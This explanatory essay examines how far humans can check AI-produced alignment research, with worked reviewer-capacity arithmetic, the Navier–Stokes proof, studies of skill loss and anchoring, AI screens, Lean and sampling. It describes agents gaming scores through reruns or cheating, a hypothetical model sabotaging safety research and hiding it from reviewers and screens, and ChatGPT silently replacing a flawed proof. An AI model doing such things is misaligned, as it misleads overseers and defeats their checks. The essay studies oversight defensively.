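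People may not keep even the choice of research direction. In April, the agents did better when each started from a different, loosely described approach, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas. But in August, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The later agents used a newer model and started with a literature review, either of which might explain the difference.

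Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect agents trained only to get good results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, at which point science would be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", or repeatedly pushing up a score. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow. The Fields medallists made much the same complaint about AI proofs. Alignment researchers also have a practical reason to want understanding, because someone who doesn't know why a safety method works will struggle to predict when it will stop working.

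Alignment researchers could directly measure how well they judge AI-written work. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes an experiment to test how often human researchers spot the flaws in a model's safety research, but its author is no longer seriously working on the project.

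## How much automated alignment research people could check

Reviewers who spot most of the flaws in what they read will still miss most flaws overall if they have time to read only a little. The share of AI-produced research that people can check depends on four quantities:

share checked = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ (results × hours per check)

The fraction of automated alignment research that people could check is the time reviewers have divided by the time they would need to check all of it. Dividing the reviewers' time by the hours each check takes gives the number of results they can check. The number they can understand, which is the other part of their oversight capacity, is usually smaller.

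### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an AI company has 40 people who can each spend 10 hours a week reviewing alignment research. Its agents produce 200 results a week, and a person needs eight hours to check one. Checking them all would take 1,600 hours a week, but the reviewers have only 400, so they can check 50 results a week, or 25%.

If 5% of the results are flawed, the agents produce 10 flawed results a week. On average, 2.5 of these are among the 50 that people read. Reviewers who catch 80% of the flawed results they read will find 2, and the other 8 will go undetected.

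Now the company adds an AI screen that reads all 200 results and catches half of the 10 flaws. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, the reviewers find a fifth of the remaining 5, so the screen and the reviewers together find 6.

The screen may instead miss the same flaws that reviewers miss. Suppose 8 of the 10 flaws are ordinary mistakes that people always catch when they read the result, and the other 2 are too subtle for either people or the screen to catch. The screen finds 5 of the ordinary flaws. The reviewers, who still read a quarter of the results, find on average 0.75 of the remaining 3, for a total of 5.75.

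| Flaws found, out of 10 | People read 25% of results | People read everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI screen | 2 | 8 |
| Screen with unrelated mistakes | 6 | 9 |
| Screen with the same blind spots | 5.75 | 8 |

Blind spots that people share with the screen matter little while people are short of time, because most of the flaws they miss are in results they never opened. They matter more when people read everything, because the screen then catches nothing that people wouldn't have found alone. The 2 subtle flaws go unnoticed however much anyone reads, and they could be the worst ones, since a model that sabotaged its research would try to hide it.

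An AI screen also uses up reviewers' time if it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags a tenth of the 190 sound results, reviewers have 24 flagged results to check each week. At eight hours each, these would take 192 of their 400 hours.

### More results for the same reviewers

If the agents produced 2,000 results a week and nothing else changed, people would check 2.5% of them. They would still find 2 flaws a week but miss 98. To check 25% again, the company would need 400 reviewers or a way to check a result in 48 minutes.

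A company can add agents much faster than it can train reviewers. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, some mathematicians expected checking them to take months. But people don't have to check everything that agents try. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents made 1,601 attempts to fix ten faults. If a developer used only the best method for each fault, reviewers would have ten results to check. However, the best of about 150 attempts is more likely than a typical one to have got its score through luck or cheating, so reviewers would have to examine it more carefully and know how many other attempts the agents had made.

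Some new reviewers may come from other fields. Most young mathematicians in the MIT survey thought they had become less likely to stay in academia, and Jacob Tsimerman has already left for OpenAI's safety team. Mathematicians could probably learn to check theoretical work fairly quickly, but judging whether an experiment measures deception takes different experience.

Reviewing faster helps only if reviewers don't miss many more flaws. If they spent four hours on each result, they would read twice as many, but they would still find 2 flaws if they caught 40% of them instead of 80%. A developer could instead limit how many findings its agents submit, as the STOC conference limits authors to five papers each.

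### How long people took over the Navier–Stokes proof

Nobody seems to have measured how long people need to check a large sample of AI-written alignment studies, but mathematicians' reading of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a well-documented example of how much longer reading can take than writing.

About 10,000 agents produced the Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). OpenAI then needed 17 hours to verify it in Lean. A blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the Lean version by hand. The estimate starts with 40 hours a page, an old rule of thumb for formalizing undergraduate textbooks, and multiplies it by 20 because research papers are denser. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a tenth of the total would take one person more than six years of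 full-time work.

Lean therefore removed most of the work of confirming that the theorem is true, but people still had to read the paper to learn anything from it. Soon after the announcement, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages. The first two follow-up papers took the result as stated and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

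A related proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI, was much easier to learn about. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster told NPR that his rushed write-up wasn't very good either, so talking to someone who understood the proof is probably what helped Tao. Reviewers of work done entirely by agents may have nobody like that to call. They could question the agents, but an agent's explanation might be wrong too.

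Two mathematicians at Fudan University, Lei and Ren, did work through OpenAI's proof in detail. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) gives a "readable and accessible version" of one part of the proof. They claimed no original mathematics, and their version of that part takes up at least 179 pages, more than OpenAI's whole manuscript. *Part II* (2026) covers the rest, and in it they acknowledge help from AI tools in preparing and polishing the text. Their *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (27 November 2026) removes several stages of the construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure, which clearly required understanding much of the original proof.

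If each of them spent 20 hours a week on the proof, which is only a guess, they needed about 450 hours over the eleven weeks. The 40 reviewers in the example have 400 hours a week for all 200 results. Most alignment studies are far shorter than this proof, and reviewers can confirm a benchmark score with less work. But alignment researchers usually can't use Lean to check whether the conclusion is true before they start reading.

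### Skill loss after using AI

Checking results is useful only if people can still recognise a flaw, and using AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that helps doctors performing colonoscopies spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

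The patients before and after weren't the same, so the tool may not have caused the fall. Some of the known differences make the result look stronger, however. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences. But they didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when doctors do much of their looking, and a change in that time could explain the fall.

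*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that doctors really lost skill: the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. This objection seems weak, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fact that doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before is more reassuring. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the adenoma study.

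If the reviewers in the example lost skill in the same proportion, they would catch about 63% of the flaws in what they read instead of 80%, and 16% of all flaws instead of 20%. A tenfold increase in results would reduce the share of all flaws caught much more, to 2%.

Newer experiments mostly involve people learning or practising simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which would give the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily.

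In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the people who struggled most may have asked more. People's scores while using AI also overestimated how well they did without it. A manager who judges reviewers by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they review on their own.

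How people use AI seems to affect how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two trials with opposite results. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both trials, people who used AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it do the work. However, participants chose how to use it, so keener learners may have asked for more explanations.

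*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments of this kind don't establish lasting skill loss. They also provide little evidence about whether an experienced alignment researcher would get worse at finding flaws. They are more worrying for beginners, who still have to learn the skill, and alignment research is a young field with many of them.

### Anchoring and illusions of understanding

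Reviewers may not notice that they are missing more. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how deeply they understand something. They may also believe that they are considering every reasonable hypothesis, rather than only those AI tools can handle, or that the tools are objective. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often this happens, but a reviewer who is misled by a fluent explanation will probably stop reading too soon and record the result as checked.

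*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how experts treat AI drafts. In the study, 13 climate scientists assessed the stability of a large system of Atlantic currents. Google's Gemini drafted an outline and then a report, and the scientists revised both over five weeks in late 2025. They spent about 46 hours in total and estimated that such work would normally take 100 to 200. The final report kept the content of 94% of the sentences in Gemini's draft report, but 58% of the final report's sentences had no counterpart in that draft.

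Some of the changes were important. The draft claimed that scientists fully agreed the currents were weakening, and the scientists who revised it contradicted this. The draft also expressed medium confidence that human activity was responsible for the weakening, which they reduced to low. Gemini tended to understate conflicts in the evidence, which would be a serious fault in a report on whether a model is safe to release.

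In a survey afterwards, four of the 13 scientists agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, six were neutral and three disagreed. Nine trusted the AI partly, four did not trust it at all, and none trusted it fully.

Buck and colleagues conclude that the draft did not limit the assessment, because the scientists added so much to it. This goes too far, since the study had no control group to show what scientists would have written from a blank page. The scientists were also among the study's authors, as were several Google DeepMind employees. People are poor judges of their own anchoring, so more than four may have experienced it. Whether the draft limited the scientists matters for alignment because conceptual alignment research, like their task, cannot be settled by experiment.

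### Eager and reluctant communities

The record of different disciplines suggests that a community that eagerly delegates research to AI may stop training people who can check the results. A reluctant community keeps those people, but they learn little about how the tools fail.

AI companies are relatively eager to hand research over to AI. Their agents now do much of the troubleshooting that used to teach junior researchers what a suspicious result looks like. Minas Karamanis's imaginary student Bob, who finished a year's project without learning to do research, would make a poor reviewer. Yet nobody has shown that any research community has lost its ability to check results because its junior members missed this training, and agents capable of long projects are too new for such a loss to be obvious.

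Qualitative research illustrates the other risk. Most of the quotations Copilot gave Jowsey and her colleagues for one set of interviews were invented, whereas De Paoli got much better results by dividing the same task into steps. People who used these tools every day would probably have known to divide it. Similarly, an alignment researcher who had never worked with agents might not think to ask whether the agents had rerun an experiment until they got a lucky score.

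Many crystallographers start from AlphaFold's predictions but still check the final structures against X-ray data, so they keep practising the skill and learn how the program fails. Alignment teams could do something similar by having every reviewer carry out some studies without AI and compare the results with what agents produce. This would work best for experiments, because reviewers have nothing like X-ray data for checking a conceptual argument.

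### AI reviewers

One objection to these estimates is that AI can do the checking too. It already makes some checks much faster. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. It found a mismatch in under four minutes, which they then confirmed themselves. If AI can point to the exact line that is wrong, a person may need only minutes to check a result that would otherwise take eight hours.

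AI reviewers are less helpful when they find nothing wrong, because they may all have missed the same thing. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find mistakes in a promising mathematical argument, then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, since their errors are not independent. In the example, three AI screens that each caught half of all flaws would together miss about 1 of the 10 if their errors were independent, but 5 if they all caught the same half.

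AI judges can also be too generous, as when they rated nearly every scientific hypothesis as fairly good. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can test its AI reviewers by planting known flaws in some results and counting how many the reviewers catch, but this only covers kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of.

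### Formal checking

Lean can check in hours a proof that would take people years to check, but its certificate covers only what is written in Lean. Formal checking therefore doesn't remove the limit on how much people could check, even for research that consists of proofs. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example. They wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it supplied a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it despite the error in the original.

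Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't say the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who used the paper's lemma in the belief that Lean had checked it would be mistaken, because Lean checked only the weaker version.

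Alignment researchers could use formal checking for mathematical results and some software. But most of their conclusions are about how a trained model will behave, and nobody has a formal definition of "this model is not scheming" that a proof assistant could check a real model against.

### Sampling

Reviewers who can't read every result can check a random sample to estimate how many of the rest are flawed. A sample of 50 gives almost as good an estimate for 20,000 results as for 2,000. If reviewers find nothing wrong in the 50, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the results have flaws they can recognise.

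Checking a random sample of results helps people decide whether to trust a group of agents in general, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster. If an agent sabotaged one result in 1,000, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including a sabotaged one. It would therefore make sense to read every result that a decision to release a model depends on, and to sample the rest. Someone still has to work out which results those are, and a shared assumption can affect many studies that each look unimportant.

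### Outside evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outsiders to check their work. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

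Six more people checking results for 40 hours a week would modestly raise the share that the reviewers in the example could check, from 25% to 40%. If the agents produced ten times as many results, that share would fall to 4%. The added reviewers' independence probably matters more than their number. Employees may hesitate to delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months, while outsiders with enough access can look into results that the company would rather not discuss. But outsiders who trained in the same small field may share the employees' assumptions about how models behave. OpenAI's assessors also work within an agreed scope, and although they publish independently, the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.
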